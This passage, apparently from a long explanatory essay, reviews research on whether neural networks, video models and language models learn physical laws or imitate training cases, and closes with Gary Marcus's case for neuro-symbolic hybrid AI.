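where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The network had never had to output a force, but a learner that had worked out Newton's law from the orbits should need very little help to do so. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it a little further on a new task. They gave it the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

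They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. A planet's orbit around a much heavier sun doesn't depend on the planet's mass, so nobody could work out this force from the orbit alone. But the network also got two true values from each test system, which left only the distance to account for within that system. Finally, they ran a symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on five samples of the network's predictions:

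| Sample | Formula recovered (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas don't contain the distance. To check that the search could succeed, Vafa and colleagues tried it on a much simpler learner that had the true masses, positions and velocities. This learner predicted each force from the two most similar cases in its training data, and the search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

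Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Some readers may reasonably doubt that the evidence supports this conclusion, because the five samples were random draws from the predictions of one fine-tuned network.

The network can't follow five laws for the same kind of solar system. More likely, no short formula fits its predictions, and the search returned a different one each time by chance. The result is good evidence that the network didn't use Newton's law, but weak evidence that it used five other laws.

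In another test, which doesn't depend on finding a formula, they made up 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on 100 examples of each task. If the network had organized orbits by these quantities, the copies should have given similar answers for physically similar situations. Instead, the copies often gave different answers for similar situations and similar answers for very different ones.

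Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on the board game Othello, and the results give a clue to what such networks learn instead of the physical law. After a network had learned to predict moves, they had it reconstruct the board. It often got squares wrong, but its incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Predicting the next move had required only enough information about the board to determine which moves were legal.

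### Getting Kepler or Newton from the same kind of network

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, which was random at first. The initial codes therefore didn't show that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, just as DeJong's scrambled digits don't show a person their order. Training only partly fixed this, and a network can't calculate distances without a good map of space.

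Liu and colleagues gave a similar network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to its training inputs, so that it learned to recover from its own small errors, and varied how many past positions it could see. Then they checked how accurately they could read two things from its internal activity, the force on the planet and the shape of the ellipse. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
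|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long history the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, and with a short one it calculated forces, as Newton did. A little algebra shows why two positions have this effect. For a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. The network only has to learn the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only two positions has to calculate something equivalent to the force, because it doesn't see enough of the orbit to continue an ellipse.

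This makes the result a little less impressive. The task was also easier than the original one, because all the suns had the same mass. Vafa and colleagues varied the mass, which can't be worked out from two positions. Liu and colleagues looked for the force inside the network but didn't test whether it could use the force for a new task. Still, they showed that a general-purpose network can learn to compute forces from positions without anyone writing the law into it.

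The network that fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, made better long-range predictions, because a long history makes a learner less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between the two networks by their accuracy on orbits would therefore have picked the ellipse-fitting one.

### Copying the nearest ball

Video models had already shown a similar weakness. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators from scratch on simulated balls that rolled at constant speed, collided or fell in an arc. Each generator got the first few frames of a clip and produced the rest, and a program measured the balls' speeds in the generated frames.

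Training speeds ranged from 1 to 4. For balls rolling at constant speed, one of the larger models, trained on 3 million clips, had an average speed error of 0.012 within the training range, barely above the measuring program's own error of 0.010. For speeds or sizes outside the range, its error was 0.427. Errors in collisions were about ten times as large outside the range as inside it. More data didn't reliably help. As the training set for a medium-sized model grew from 30,000 clips to 300,000 and then 3 million, its out-of-range error for rolling balls fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

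A rolling ball follows a very simple law. In each frame, it moves as far as it did in the one before. If it was at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, it will be at 2.5 next, whether or not the learner has ever seen a ball move that fast. The generators seem instead to have imitated the most similar training clip, which Kang and colleagues call case-based generalization.

In one experiment, the generator trained only on fast balls moving to the right. When given a slow ball, it tended to make the ball speed up. When the researchers added mirror images of the training clips, some slow balls turned around partway through. In another experiment, the generator trained on red balls and blue squares. In all 1,400 tests, it then changed blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls as soon as it began generating video.

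By pairing features in this way, Kang and colleagues found that the generators preserved color first, then size, then speed, and shape last. They suggest that this order reflects how many pixels each change affects. Recoloring a ball alters nearly all of its pixels, but turning it into a square alters only those at the corners. When they used a ball and a ring, which differ in many more pixels, the generators no longer always preserved color over shape. If they are right, the generators relied on similarity in appearance, including color, which a domain theory would have excluded because it has no effect on how a ball rolls.

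The generators did better when a new case lay between familiar ones. When the researchers left out a block of speed combinations for two colliding balls but kept those all around it, errors on the omitted combinations stayed small. Training on more combinations of objects also helped. In a separate experiment, each scene contained four of eight types of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. People judged 67% of the videos of unfamiliar combinations physically implausible when the generator had trained on six combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60.

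### A network that detects impossible events

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the other side, from tests of Meta's V-JEPA system. During training, parts of ordinary videos are hidden, and the network predicts an abstract summary of what is missing instead of the exact pixels. The network also learns how to make these summaries, so it can leave out unpredictable details such as the flicker of leaves.

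Garrido and colleagues adapted the violation-of-expectation method. They showed V-JEPA two matching videos, one possible and one impossible, and measured how far its predictions were from what came next. They counted a pair as correct if the error was larger for the impossible video, so guessing would give 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a test that includes objects that vanish behind screens. It scored 66% on a second test, GRASP, and 62% on a third, InfLevel, which Baillargeon and Marcus helped create. A network that predicted pixels and two models that answered in text, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored close to chance.

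Even a version trained on 128 hours of unique video got more than 70% right on every property in IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues argue that a network can therefore learn intuitive physics without the inborn knowledge that some psychologists attribute to infants.

But V-JEPA did much better on some physical properties than on others. On GRASP's support events it scored 98%, compared with 58% for untrained networks, yet it did no better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether one solid object can pass through another. It also did poorly on the InfLevel tests that require remembering an earlier event, perhaps because it can process only three or four seconds of video at a time. Infants in the false-bottom experiment needed that kind of memory, since they saw the inside of each cover before it came down. The researchers also chose the length of video that gave each model its best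 score on each property, which probably raised all the scores somewhat.

A harder test gave a very different result. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. They tested it and three other models on IntPhys2, which has more realistic lighting and moving cameras:

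| Model | Training video | Score |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | more than 1.73 million hours | 52% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | children's head cameras | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of tutorials | 54% |
| People | | 96% |

The last of these networks came from Garrido and colleagues' 128-hour experiment. It had learned enough for the old test but not for the new one. Training on more than 10,000 times as much video did not change the score either.

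An average prediction error can also mislead, because it may rise for reasons unrelated to the impossible event. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) proposes measuring the error only where and when the violation becomes visible. Some violations are easier to detect than others. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that a newer network's error rises when an object jumps to a random place, but a learner can notice such a jump without knowing why boxes fall.

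### The box at the edge of the desk in 2026

The strictest recent test, *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026), uses almost the same problem as the infant studies. It gave 11 current video models pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one simulated task, a 20-centimeter box rests at the edge of a desk. Its center is slightly short of the edge in one picture, so it stays, and slightly past the edge in the other, so it falls. A model gets credit only if it continues both pictures correctly, so random guessing would earn 25%.

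The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, got 18.3%. It solved 31.3% of the pairs based on real-world scenes but only 5.3% of the simulated ones, and no other model did better on the simulations. Models scored below chance because they usually produced the same outcome for both pictures, which guarantees one mistake, not because they had the physics backward. They were about as likely to change the outcome after a shift that made no physical difference as after one that did. Larger models and models trained specifically for physical tasks did little better.

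Infants at 11 months already use the rule that a box stays up if at least half of its bottom is supported. The box in this task isn't lopsided, so that rule would solve every pair. The hardest pairs, with 54% of the bottom supported in one picture and 46% in the other, require finer judgments than the infant experiments did, but in the easiest pairs the figures are about 72% and 28%.

Some of the errors come from drawing the outcome, since the best model's score rose to 73.7% when Luo and colleagues put the correct outcome in the prompt. Most of the remaining errors come from failing to extract the relevant measurement from the picture. Gemini 4 Argon, a model that takes in images and answers in text, solved 87.3% of the real-world pairs from the same pictures. When it could write programs to measure the pictures, it solved 93.3%, and it made no mistakes on a series of simulated boxes placed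 at 30 distances from the edge. Adding a physics simulator changed only 4 of 761 answers.

Other work from 2026 also reports that video generators still have trouble with causes. *MotionInsight* (2026) describes a generated skateboard that starts moving although nothing visibly pushes it. The current failure is therefore specific to video generators, not common to AI systems in general.

### Counting the experience on both sides

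It would be unfair to compare an infant's three pairs of boxes with a network's 10 million solar systems. The infant had been watching objects for 11 months before the lesson, and the solar systems correspond to those months. If an infant is awake for ten hours a day, that comes to about 3,300 hours:

| Learner | Earlier experience | Examples of the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Infant of 11 months | about 3,300 waking hours | 3 pairs of events |
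| Orbit network | 10 million solar systems, seen 25 times each | 100 for each small task |
| Generator of rolling balls | 3 million clips, or about 2,700 hours | none |
| V-JEPA, smallest training set | 128 hours, replayed to make 30 years | none |
| V-JEPA 2 | more than 1.73 million hours | none |

By this count, an infant doesn't always have less experience than a network. The video in V-JEPA's smallest training set lasts about 4% as long as an infant's waking life, although training repeated it about 2,000 times. The rolling-ball generator trained on nearly as many hours of video as an infant has been awake, all showing a single ball moving in a straight line, and it still didn't learn to continue the motion at an unfamiliar speed.

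Hours of video also leave out much of what an infant experiences. Infants feel how heavy things are, drop them and choose what to look at next. Su and colleagues suggest that such actions may be essential, and note that their 472 hours of video are far less than a child sees. If Baillargeon is right that infants are born with a principle about objects, evolution has also supplied some of the domain theory, and nobody knows how many hours of video would be equivalent to that.

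The infant's lesson is most comparable to the network's fine-tuning, since both follow a long period of general experience. The infants needed fewer examples, but their test was easier because they had to react to a box that should have fallen, whereas the orbit network had to produce accurate numbers. None of these studies showed a pretrained video model three pairs of lopsided boxes and then tested it on a new one.

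### The learner or the training task

These failures may show a limit of statistical learning. Within the training range, a law and a good imitation of it make the same predictions, so the training score can't distinguish them, even with more examples from that range. A lack of experiments doesn't explain the rolling-ball results either, because the simulator varied speed and size independently, as a careful experimenter would. Marcus uses failures like these to argue for hybrid systems. In an explanation-based learner, an explanation of why a ball keeps rolling would justify applying the same rule at speed 5 as at speed 3.

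The other answer is that the networks learned what their tasks rewarded. The Othello networks kept track of legal moves because they had to predict moves. V-JEPA, which had to predict something other than pixels, did much better than a pixel predictor on the older tests. Liu and colleagues got forces from a transformer by changing its inputs. Gemini 4 Argon also learned statistically, and it could tell which box would fall.

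The evidence favors the second answer for these particular failures, but it doesn't show that explanations are unnecessary. Liu and colleagues limited their network to two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more. They built this prior knowledge into the network's design, much as people using older statistical programs built theirs into the choice of features. Gemini 4 Argon had learned from text in which people explain why things fall, so it may have acquired part of its domain theory from those explanations. Neither case shows that a network can find the law by watching alone, and *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats it as an open question whether passive video is enough.

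## Language models that propose a rule and test it

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of which explains why things fall, break or grow. Given a few examples of something new, it can use what it has learned to propose a rule, write the rule as a program, run the program on the examples and revise it if the output is wrong. Although the model's training is statistical, this procedure comes close to explanation-based learning.

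Here is a small puzzle. Each number stands for a color, with 0 for an empty cell, and one rule turns every left-hand grid into the grid on its right:

```
Pair A              Pair B              Pair C
2 0 0    0 0 0      0 2 0    0 0 0      0 0 2    0 0 0
0 0 0 →  0 0 0      0 0 0 →  0 2 0      3 0 0 →  3 0 0
0 0 3    2 0 3      0 3 0    0 3 0      0 0 0    0 0 2
```

The model has to apply the same rule to a new grid:

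```
2 0 2
0 0 0 →  ?
3 0 0
```

In the first round, the model proposes that colored cells fall until something stops them. It writes this rule as a program and runs it. The program gets pairs A and B right, but in pair C it drops the 3 into the bottom left corner when the 3 should stay in place.

In the second round, the model keeps the falling rule but limits it to 2s, because only the 3 was wrong. Each 2 falls until it reaches the bottom or a filled cell, and 3s stay put. This program gets all three pairs right. On the new grid, it leaves one 2 resting on the 3 and drops the other to the bottom.

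| Step | Explanation-based learning | The model's version |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Derive the outcome from the domain theory | Guess a process that would produce the outcome, such as falling |
| Generalize | Put variables in place of the particular objects | Write a program that works on any grid |
| Confirm | Check the rule on further cases | Run the program on the given pairs |

The model's training supplies part of the domain theory, including the fact that things fall until something holds them up. The programming language supplies the rest. Its rules define exactly what each program does, so the interpreter can work out a candidate rule's consequences without mistakes. Nobody can print the part that comes from training and check it line by line, as Mitchell's group could with its whole theory of stacking.

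The explanation is the weakest step. Falling explains the 2s, but nothing explains why the 3s stay in place. The model added that part of the rule only because it fit the examples. A learner that required explanations, as Baillargeon thinks infants do, might have rejected the correct rule.

The confirmation is also weaker than it looks, because the model was given all three pairs before it proposed the rule. The rule "whatever starts in the top row falls" also fits all three and gives the same answer for the new grid. The two rules would give different answers for a grid with a 3 in the top row. The test would be stronger if the model proposed a rule from two pairs and checked it on the third.

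Still, a grid is a much stricter test than a falling box, which has only two possible outcomes. If each of nine cells can have any of ten colors, there are a billion possible answers, so a program that filled the cells at random would almost never fit even one pair. Realistic wrong rules do better because they copy most of the cells correctly.

### The ARC-AGI results

Harder puzzles of this sort make up the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a test devised by the researcher François Chollet. The third version, released in March 2026, puts an agent into a game without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the change as a move from passive reasoning to adapting on the fly. These are the main results from late 2026:

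| Test | System | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Yi-Chia Chen's entry, December | Offline competition | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Tufa Labs' entry, December | Offline competition | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September | Standard | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, October | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, December | Provider adapter | 100% |

The competition results came out on December 4. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, while the previous year's winner had scored 24.03%. Chen's score came from puzzles that the organizers had kept hidden (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the standard result for GPT-6 Astra, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) compares it with the result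 from the adapter.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry in which several agents write and test programs separately before another agent inspects and revises their answers. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent tests its guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions. The system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on the one for ARC-AGI-3, without training on the test games. Frieder credits many design choices together, so the scores don't measure how much proposing and testing rules contributed on its own.

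### Laws that a model can't remember

A model that has read physics textbooks could produce the law of gravity from two measurements by remembering it rather than inferring it, so researchers test models on invented laws.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters 12 real physical laws, for example by changing an exponent, to produce 108 false ones. If the altered force of gravity falls with the cube of the distance, doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth, but a model that relied on memory would predict a quarter. The model chooses its own experiments, for example by setting two masses and a distance, and then submits a formula. The formula counts as correct if it has the right form, whatever the constants. Each false law appears alone and inside two larger systems, which makes 324 tasks.

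GPT-5, the best of 11 models, got 73% of the altered laws right, including 92% of the easiest and 30% of the hardest. It can't have remembered these laws, but its knowledge of the real ones surely helped. Someone who knows the real law of gravity already knows that masses and distance matter, and can look for a similar formula. Prior knowledge is supposed to work this way in explanation-based learning. But it makes the decline on harder laws difficult to interpret, because those laws are both more complicated and further from the originals.

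*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) departs further from known physics, testing models in 22 simulated worlds, some with invisible particles, extra dimensions or forces that periodically reverse. The model places particles, observes how they move and submits a program and an explanation in words. To pass, it must predict new movements accurately and identify what causes them. The best of 11 models passed only about half the worlds and consistently failed where something was hidden. Revising a formula won't help much if every version leaves out a hidden particle.

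The tasks above all made clear that there was a law to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in simulated rooms, 14 of which had one altered law, and told them only to explore. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of its attempts, and the other models never did. When the researchers told Astra to find a law and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%.

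One experiment illustrates confirmation. A red ball and a blue ball changed colors when they collided. They might have exchanged colors, or each might have flipped to the other color. Astra then collided two red balls, which would stay red if balls exchange colors but turn blue if they flip. They stayed red, which supported the exchange rule. This test was more informative than many further collisions between red and blue balls, for which both rules predict the same result.

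Yang and colleagues counted a discovery only if the law was correct and the model's experiments supported every claim in its report. Claude Opus 5 found the correct law in 16.7% of its attempts, but its experiments never supported every claim in a report. Astra's did 97.6% of the time, but only 19% of its reports gave the full law. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, is an OpenAI model like Astra, so it would be useful to repeat the scoring with a different judge.

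There is also evidence from a real problem, predicting how a language model's performance will change with its size and training data. Researchers do this with formulas called "scaling laws". *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* describes an agent whose formulas consistently made better predictions outside the original range than the formulas people had found, so it can't have got that advantage by remembering them.

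The recall objection therefore doesn't hold in general, although recall may still explain a particular success with a familiar rule. Researchers can measure how much a model's knowledge contributes by varying what they tell it about the problem. Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025) designed the tasks in *PhysGym* to allow this.

### Models that don't revise a failed rule

Proposing and testing rules works only if the model changes its rule when a test fails. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 243 attempts at NewtonBench by a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In 15.7% of them, the model identified a conflict between the evidence and its rule but kept the rule anyway. In 25.1%, it made claims that its own data didn't support.

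They then built a system that records every candidate rule with the experiments that support or contradict it. It reruns old rules on new data, considers four candidates whenever the model proposes a rule, and makes the model review the whole record before it submits an answer. Stubborn errors fell to 9.5% of attempts, and accuracy rose from 46.6% to 60.9%.

Better predictions didn't always come with better explanations. When Yu and colleagues used their system with Gemini 3.7 Flash on DiscoverPhysics, the model's prediction error fell by a factor of ten, but its score for explaining the worlds dropped from 0.539 to 0.506. A loop that checks only predictions does little to make a model work out why they are right.

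Running code can also make a model settle on a formula too early. In the original NewtonBench study, access to Python raised GPT-4.1's score from 5% to 16% but lowered GPT-5-mini's from 52% to 45%. GPT-4.1 used Python largely for arithmetic, while GPT-5-mini used it mostly to fit formulas. Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models refined a formula that was good enough and stopped looking for the right one, though they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

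### Rules checked in a simulator

Biswas, Pedrielli and Candan (2026), in *Causality by Abstraction*, made recall harder in another way, by hiding what the data were about. Their system, ruleXplain, asks GPT-4.1 for rules that connect two changing inputs to a later change in an output. In one test, the inputs were the rates of testing people with and without symptoms during an epidemic, and the output was the number of people infected each day, but GPT-4.1 received only unlabeled numbers.

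1. A search program finds 20 different testing histories that all lead to nearly the same infection curve over 100 days in a simulator. A second program picks a few representative ones.
2. GPT-4.1 reads these and writes rules in a fixed vocabulary. One says that if the first input stays low and the second rises slowly during days 0 to 14, the output will start to grow during days 15 to 29.
3. GPT-4.1 uses the rules to write a new pair of inputs, unlike the examples.
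4. The simulator runs them. If the resulting curve is too far from the original, GPT-4.1 revises the rules and tries again.

This produced six rules for the epidemic. A second test, on how temperature and sunlight affect a supermarket's electricity use, produced 13. Biswas and colleagues then compared what GPT-4.1 could do with and without the rules:

| What GPT-4.1 had | Match between the simulated and target curves |
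|---|---|
| No rules or examples | Worst |
| Rules only | Much better |
| Rules and examples | Slightly better again for the epidemic, but not for the supermarket |
| Rules only, with two new epidemic curves | Reasonably good |
| Partly reversed rules, with the same new curves | Much worse in both timing and size |

The reversed rules are the most informative control. They changed what GPT-4.1 did, so it was using the rules and not just producing plausible numbers.

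It is less clear that the rules describe real causes. On the original curves, the peaks and declines came at the right times even without rules, probably because the simulator's fixed settings largely determine the timing. Each rule refers to particular days or hours. One supermarket rule uses the weather in hours 0 to 9 to explain a decline in hours 0 to 8, so part of the supposed cause comes after the effect. GPT-4.1's instructions also described the general relationship between inputs and output, and the researchers added corrections by hand during the revisions.

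Hiding the labels also removed most of the domain theory. GPT-4.1 could generalize from the examples and confirm its rules in the simulator, but it could not explain why testing more people would change the number of infections. In that respect, ruleXplain is closer to statistical learning with a very good check on its rules. Repeating the experiment after telling the model what the numbers meant would show how much an explanation adds.

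### Does the stated explanation produce the answer?

If an interpreter runs the model's program, the program certainly produces the answer, and anyone can change a line and see the effect. The program shows what the rule is, though not why the model chose it.

When a model reasons in words and then answers by itself, it is harder to tell whether the answer came from the reasoning. *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) cites studies in which a model's answer didn't follow from its reasoning, or in which models succeeded despite invalid steps. Wiemann and colleagues cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of their written reasoning and revised a belief because of a refutation in only 26%, even when they got the right answer.

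Pal and colleagues tested whether one model's reasoning would lead other models to the same answer. They gave five models 100 medical calculations and replaced each model's reasoning with text from another model, or with text assembled sentence by sentence from several. Before the replacement text was used, a model removed any direct statement of the answer from it. Agreement rose from 25% to as much as 66%. In a second task, the models had to describe the rule behind five examples, and their agreement score rose only from 54% to 62%.

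Sharing reasoning between models also spread wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the medical calculations right with no written reasoning, but only 24% when given the reasoning of a much smaller model. The smaller model got 14% right with its own reasoning and 34% with QwQ-32B's.

Because the researchers replaced the text themselves, these results show that the text can cause an answer in a model given it, but not that it caused the original answer in the model that generated it. An explanation that produces more agreement is also not necessarily true. Further training of one small model increased the agreement its reasoning produced from 11% to 39%, but the accuracy of the models given that reasoning stayed at about 30%. Fifteen people tended to prefer the explanations that produced more agreement, though they rated only four versions.

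### The same procedure in words, graphs and code

A person who understands a procedure can usually recognize it in a different form. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do the same with planning problems. Suppose a cake takes 30 minutes to bake, and its icing takes 10 minutes to mix and then 15 to cool. If the baking and the icing can go on at the same time, both are ready after 30 minutes, not 55. The general method is to find the chain of steps that must be done in order and takes the most time.

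Researchers wrote each problem as an ordinary description in words, as a graph and as computer code. They then trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on one form and tested them on all three. Training on graphs or code worked well for those forms but didn't reliably help with descriptions. After learning the method on graphs, one model still went back to adding up all the times if a problem was in words. Infants' rules about height are similarly limited, since they apply to new covers but not to containers.

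The order of training made a large difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Correct on problems in words |
|---|---|
| Graphs, then words | 78.2% |
| Words only, for the same number of steps | 69.8% |
| Words, then graphs | 43.1% |

So the model could carry over what it had learned from graphs, but only after further training in the new form. These models are small, and larger ones may need less extra training. Still, a model can follow a rule perfectly in one format without having learned a general rule over variables. Researchers found the symbol-like mechanisms inside Llama3-70B using simple syllable patterns, so those mechanisms may not be general either.

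### Storing rules for later use

An agent that has worked out a rule can save and reuse it, as the early explanation-based programs did. Frieder's agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, which remain available after the model's working memory fills up. The record of rejected guesses keeps the agent from testing the same bad idea twice.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and compress that reasoning as it grew longer. With both settings enabled, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

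This measures memory within a game, not a library of skills that grows over hundreds of tasks. A library brings back a problem Minton measured in PRODIGY in 1988, where checking a correct rule could take more time than the rule saved. Suppose an agent reads a 50-token description of each stored skill at the start of every task. A skill that saves 4,000 tokens but applies to only one task in 100 saves an average of 40 tokens per task, so the agent would use fewer tokens without it.

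Extra material can also make the work worse. In the supermarket test, GPT-4.1 matched the electricity curve less well when it had the original examples as well as the rules, perhaps because it copied the examples too closely. That experiment only compared having the examples with not having them, so it doesn't show how large a library has to be before it does harm. To find out, researchers could give the same agent 10, 100 and 1,000 stored skills and measure its accuracy and total cost on new tasks. Some of the skills should be wrong, since an agent that fails to drop a refuted rule may store it and repeat the mistake.

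## Gary Marcus's case for hybrid AI

A language model that writes a program and runs it joins a neural network to a system of explicit symbols. Marcus has long argued that AI needs hybrids of this kind, also called neuro-symbolic systems. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, set out the argument at length, and Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, brought it up to date. In outline, it goes like this:

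1. A neural network that learns only from examples is reliable near those examples and unreliable far from them.
2. The world keeps producing cases that are far from any training example.
3. To handle such cases, a system needs abstract knowledge, much of it causal. It also has to reason with that knowledge and keep track of the situation it is reasoning about.
4. The only machinery known to handle abstract knowledge reliably is symbol manipulation, meaning operations on variables that can stand for any object.
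5. Symbol manipulation doesn't learn by itself, and it copes badly with raw images and sound.
6. So AI that people can rely on will have to combine networks and symbols.

Marcus's simplest example of an unreliable network is the one that copied 1111 as 1110. The 2020 paper adds a mathematics program that could add up 1s to a total of 6 but failed at every larger total. It also cites programs that had learned the video game Breakout but did far worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. Belle and Marcus argue that, even for inputs close to the training examples, a network gives every possible output a probability, so nothing guarantees that it won't pick one that breaks a safety rule.

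Marcus's example of abstract causal knowledge is that if you break a bottle of liquid, some of the liquid will probably escape. People can apply this rule to a bottle of any size or color, and would expect ball bearings to escape from a broken bottle too. Given a sentence about breaking a bottle of water, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, predicted that the water would roll. It also lost track of situations, placing clothes at "my mom's house" after a sentence about someone leaving them at the dry cleaner's and not yet picking them up. Current models answer questions like these correctly, so these failures are now better evidence about GPT-2 than about neural networks in general.

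The case against using symbols alone is easier to accept. Belle and Marcus give the example of images. Even at 16 by 16 pixels, there are 2^256 (about 10^77) possible black-and-white images, and nobody can write rules that sort them into cats and dogs.

The weakest step is the claim that symbol manipulation is the only known machinery for reliable reasoning. This claim rests on a lack of alternatives, so a network that reasoned reliably without built-in symbols would seriously weaken it. Belle and Marcus are fairly careful, calling the neuro-symbolic approach "likely necessary" for progress but not sufficient.

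### What Marcus wants to build

Marcus proposed four lines of work: hybrid architectures, a large store of abstract and causal knowledge, tools for reasoning with that knowledge, and cognitive models. A cognitive model is a running record of a situation, for example of who is in a story, what they own and what they know at each point. He would build in basic frameworks for time, space and causality, and have the system learn most of the rest.

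Marcus's proposal is most concrete about containers. With Ernest Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue, he wrote a set of general axioms, for example that two objects can't overlap in space and that a closed container completely surrounds an inner cavity. None of the axioms is specific to kettles, but Marcus hopes a system could use them to derive that the water in a kettle with its lid on can come out only through the spout, and then work out how to pour from an antique kettle whose spout is hidden.

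This is very close to explanation-based learning. The axioms are a domain theory, and the conclusion about kettles follows from them just as the stacking rule followed from facts about weight. Marcus also hopes for a new form of learning that uses prior knowledge and reasoning to draw general rules from data. As in explanation-based learning, the built-in knowledge is meant to leave the learner with fewer rules to search through.

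But EBL is a way of learning, and Marcus mainly describes what a finished system should contain. His proposal has no procedure for getting from one broken bottle to the rule about bottles, and in 2020 he knew of no system that could learn axioms like those about containers. A hybrid also doesn't have to use EBL. AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go grandmaster, combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, but it didn't explain an example and generalize the explanation. Some EBL systems weren't hybrids either. The stacking program of 1986 had no neural network, and the theory in Mitchell and Thrun's robot learner consisted of networks with no symbols.

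Writing a domain theory by hand can take thousands of person-years, as it did for Cyc. Doug Lenat began the project in 1984 to write down common sense in logical form, and Marcus concedes that the payoff has not been compelling. Cyc could draw subtle conclusions about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after people had translated the story into logic. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that Cyc now has more than 25 million axioms. In the same article, the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling calls turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea", because rules such as "people love their children" have exceptions. DeJong's example of "birds fly" has the same problem. Marcus accepts this objection and asks for systems that can represent both rules and their exceptions.

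A hybrid also may not provide the causal knowledge that Marcus wants. Belle and Marcus acknowledge in a footnote that joining neural networks to symbols does not directly address causality. Symbols can express the false rule that a falling barometer causes a storm as easily as they can express a true causal rule.

### What the symbols do in different hybrids

People have classified hybrids in several ways. The table sorts some of the main kinds by the job of the symbolic part, with examples from Marcus, Belle and Marcus and Scientific American:

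| What the symbolic part does | Example | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Stores facts | Google Search | Networks help to interpret the query, and an explicit graph of facts supplies information |
| Guides training | Logic tensor networks | Logical statements get a truth value between 0 and 1, which training tries to raise |
| Searches | AlphaGo | Networks pick out promising moves, and a search tree follows them up |
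| Answers questions about a scene | Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner | A network recognizes the objects, and a program works out how they are related |
| Checks | AlphaProof | A language model proposes steps in a proof, and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects them |
| Calculates | Program-Aided Language model | A language model turns a problem into Python code, and an interpreter runs it |

The effect of symbols depends heavily on whether they act during training or afterward. A rule that only guides training, as in Mitchell and Thrun's slopes or Sun and DeJong's erased pixels, influences what the network learns. Belle and Marcus warn that the network may not obey such a rule after training, and may even learn something the rule's author didn't intend. Lean, which applies its rules after training, rejects every faulty step.

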